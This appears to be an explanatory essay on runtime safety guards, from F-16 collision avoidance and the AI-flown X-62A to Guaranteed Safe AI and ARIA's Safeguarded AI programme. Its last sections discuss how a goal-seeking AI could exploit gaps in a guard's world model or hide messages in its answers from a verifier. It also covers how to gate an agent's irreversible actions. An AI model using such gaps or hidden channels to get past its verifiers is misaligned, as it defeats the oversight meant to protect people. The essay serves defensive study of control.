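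Ordinary Simplex requires a proof that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation. Before the main controller's next command takes effect, the guard checks that the fallback has a safe plan from the state the command would lead to. If there is no such plan, the guard carries out the last plan that passed. This means the fallback can be a neural network too. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the guard provably prevented collisions in the model.

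### A guard that saves pilots

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

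Auto GCAS has the same parts as the guard on the car. Its fallback is the roll and pull-up. It constantly calculates the path this manoeuvre would follow and starts the manoeuvre when that path is about to meet the terrain, as an engineer explained to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Because it acts at the last instant, it rarely interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it gets its position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a digital map. An error in either could make it fail.

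AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. AFRL helped develop the system, and confirming its 98% estimate would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the rescues. But the rescues are strong evidence that a guard can work without any model of the controller it overrides, here a human pilot.

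### The AI-flown X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test unusual flight controllers. In December 2022, learned controllers began flying it for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they had learned to dogfight in billions of simulations. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights, but some differences from the simulations.

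The aircraft's main protection was its "safety trips", which were much older than the AI. According to The Air Current, engineers had proven them in the late 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, steady the aircraft and hand it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said the aircraft can still seem to be in trouble for a moment after a trip. He also said every AI flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

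The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the X-62A had made 21 test flights by September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code. That month, it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which would put them just over a second from meeting if that was their closing speed.

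The AI broke none of the training rules during these tests. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the safety pilots never had to switch it off during the dogfights, though this does not show how often the automatic trips activated. The results of the dogfights are classified. The engineers were reprogramming the controller almost daily, but even if all 21 flights had used the same controller, a record with no violations would be consistent with violations on up to 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The record therefore supports a claim about the guarded aircraft with its pilots much better than a claim about the AI alone. In 2024, the school's commandant said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify a learned controller for flight-critical use.

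A newer guard flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Instead of switching abruptly, it blends the pilot's command with the fallback's, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have during the fallback, a level half-turn, if it began the turn now. The designer chooses β. With β = 1, the guard's share of control is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero. A theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays within its limits if it follows the model's equations.

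The guard completed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. It held the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as control passed back and forth. The guard is itself a feedback controller, so it can cause mild hunting. In other tests, the force on the pilot briefly exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, although the guard never commanded more than 4. The model treated the aircraft's response as a single lag, but the real response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model.

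A human was flying in all of these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related guard on a neural-network pilot, but only in simulation. The researchers designed the guard with a simple model and tested it on a detailed model of the X-62A, where it kept the aircraft within its limits after tuning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly in formation with another aircraft, the safety trips would serve as a second guard, and a human pilot would watch, ready to take over.

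### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general version for AI systems with much more autonomy. Nora Ammann, who now directs the British programme, summarises the design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The AI does not act on the world directly. Its proposed actions must first pass a check with three components:

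- The world model describes what could happen as a result of an action.
- The safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the action meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a proven limit on the probability of failure.

In the braking example, the world model is the equations for the car, the specification is "never touch the lorry", and the verifier is a program that compares two distances.

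Ammann stresses that the world model does not have to be exact and can give ranges, provided the true values lie inside them. Suppose engineers know only that the brakes slow the car by between 4 and 6 m/s² and that the distance reading is correct to within a metre. The guard then uses the worst case, 4 m/s² and a metre less than the reading, and acts at 10 + 50 + 1 = 61 metres. This is 11 metres earlier than with the exact model, but the guarantee holds for every value within the ranges. A separate monitor can compare the car's actual motion with the model and switch to a more cautious controller if they differ.

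### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding this approach in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, known as davidad. The programme's 2024 thesis aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Only one of the plan's three parts has kept its original direction.

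| Part of the 2024 plan | Purpose | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Expanded it, with £18 million from the machine-learning part, and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | Specialised AI systems that could use this software | Cancelled it |
| Applications | Guarded AI in physical systems | Dropped the second call for physical projects, let the first ones finish, and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

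The change began in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad wrote that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon learn to write formal models and proofs without a dedicated team. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected every application for the machine-learning funding. ARIA stopped the competition for that funding shortly before the deadline.

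ARIA dropped the physical applications a few months later. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that they were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA concluded had turned out to be false. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with secure software.

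Claude's proofs for software libraries support davidad's forecast about general-purpose models. The loss of the gatekeeper plan is more serious for the original idea, because even a gate with a good proof protects nobody from an AI system that users can run without it. But ARIA's reasons don't include a finding that guards fail on physical machines, and the programme turned away from them before trying them at scale.

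The programme has few results in physical control so far. The project that ARIA highlights concerns medicine supply chains. A start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their work and identified promising uses, which it is now developing with industrial partners. This work lays the groundwork for guarded decisions but does not yet test them. The new thesis still lists systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among its later goals, and Ammann leaves open whether to invite more applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

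One suggested demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use. DARPA's HACMS programme gives some reason to think such a firewall would keep attackers out, but the firewall would not stop a legitimate controller from balancing the grid badly.

### Is the model good enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal whom Ammann quotes, argues that any guarantee will concern a "severely simplified" picture of the world. For example, engineers proved properties of the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but nothing about the landing itself. Ammann replies that a simplified model can still support a true guarantee if its ranges are wide enough. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, adds in a comment on Ammann's article that every branch of engineering uses simplified models and design rules to cope with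 a complicated world.

The reply works for the stopped lorry. A few measured ranges cover almost everything that matters, and the specification of where the car may drive can deal with the remaining cases, such as black ice. But on real streets, a parked van may hide a child. If the guard must allow for a child stepping out 5 metres ahead, the car must pass every van at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h), because 5 × 0.5 + 5²/10 = 5 metres. Allowing for each extra possibility makes the guarantee more credible but slows the car. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, doubts that anyone can find ranges that are both true and narrow enough to be useful.

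Ammann considers the method suitable for balancing an electricity grid, among other tasks. Suppose the grid's spinning generators store 120 gigajoules and a plant supplying 1 gigawatt fails. The frequency, normally 50 hertz, starts to fall at about 50 × 1/(2 × 120) = 0.21 hertz per second, so without a response it would reach 49 hertz in about five seconds. A guard could reject any schedule from an AI if the reserves in it could not replace the largest plant's output in that time.

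The physics here is reliable, but the list of possible failures may not be. In August 2019, a gas plant, a large offshore wind farm and many small generators stopped supplying power almost simultaneously after a lightning strike in England. The grid was holding reserves for a loss of about 1 gigawatt, but the actual loss was larger, and about a million customers lost power. A verified guard that assumed the same maximum loss would have approved that day's schedule. Its proof would have been correct, but the grid would have been outside the proof's assumptions, as in Rohrs's counterexample in adaptive control.

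An open-ended agent is much harder to model because its actions take effect through people. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone would give sound limits for human psychology. She does not claim to know how, and she excludes chatbots and other tasks that depend on what particular individuals do. She and Dickson therefore mostly agree about such agents. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters cite dangerous general AI to argue that the method is important, but cite closed, well-understood tasks to argue that it is feasible.

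Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, and that securing power, water and software would limit the damage a rogue AI could do. That is a reason to fund the work, but it supports a different safety claim, about how well society would withstand an attack rather than whether a given agent will behave safely.

### Missing data and machines that differ from their proofs

Even a good model needs data on the present state of the world. Dickson gives the example of a machine that makes DNA. He argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body, with far more data than anyone can collect. Ammann and Omohundro both propose solving an easier problem. Ammann would check whether any protein that a virus makes could let it enter a human cell, and accept that this check would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro would have a safety board list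 the permitted sequences and prove only that the machine makes nothing else.

Omohundro's list is the easier of the two to verify, because the board makes the biological judgement and the proof has to cover only the machine. A payment gate for an AI agent could likewise check that a supplier is on an approved list, but not that the invoice is honest.

The car needs only its speed, its distance from the obstacle and a lower limit on its braking, but something must first recognise the obstacle. Radar can measure the distance to a lorry fairly directly. If the guard relies on a learned vision network to find pedestrians, its guarantee depends on the network detecting them. The grid operator has to collect many more measurements, which may omit small generators and often omit rooftop solar panels.

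Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These can establish that a car is running the verified software, but not that its brake pads are still thick enough. Checking the pads requires regular brake tests, which are cheap and familiar. A person using an AI agent over the internet cannot inspect the computer at the other end, so they would have to trust the hardware's signature or an outside inspector.

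Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring for surprises but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the monitor checks for signs that it is wrong. On a slippery road, for example, the car would brake more weakly than the model allows. The monitor might detect this too late to help, so the car should test its grip before it needs to stop.

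### Guards against an AI that looks for gaps

Omohundro's strongest reason for wanting proofs is that a powerful AI would find and exploit any weakness, so he argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. Steam engines and bridges are weak counterexamples because they contained no controller that searched for ways to break them. Auto GCAS has not faced such a controller either, since an unconscious pilot is not trying to defeat it.

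By the same argument, the gap between model and world is more dangerous when an AI searches widely for ways to reach its goal, because it may find the rare state in which the guard's model is wrong, even if ordinary use would never reach it. To defend against hidden messages in an AI's answers, Ammann proposes that the verifier accept an answer only with proof that it is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a grid schedule if the specification picks out a single best one, but not for a letter to a customer, which has many acceptable versions.

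An open-ended agent also lacks an obvious equivalent of the brakes. Halting it does not recall an email it has already sent, and halting it halfway through moving a database may itself do harm. Designers can apply the braking rule by letting the agent act freely only where a trusted program can restore the previous state. This would allow it to edit a file that has a backup, but not to send an email. The guard would have to intervene before the email was sent, and someone would still have to decide whether the email was safe.
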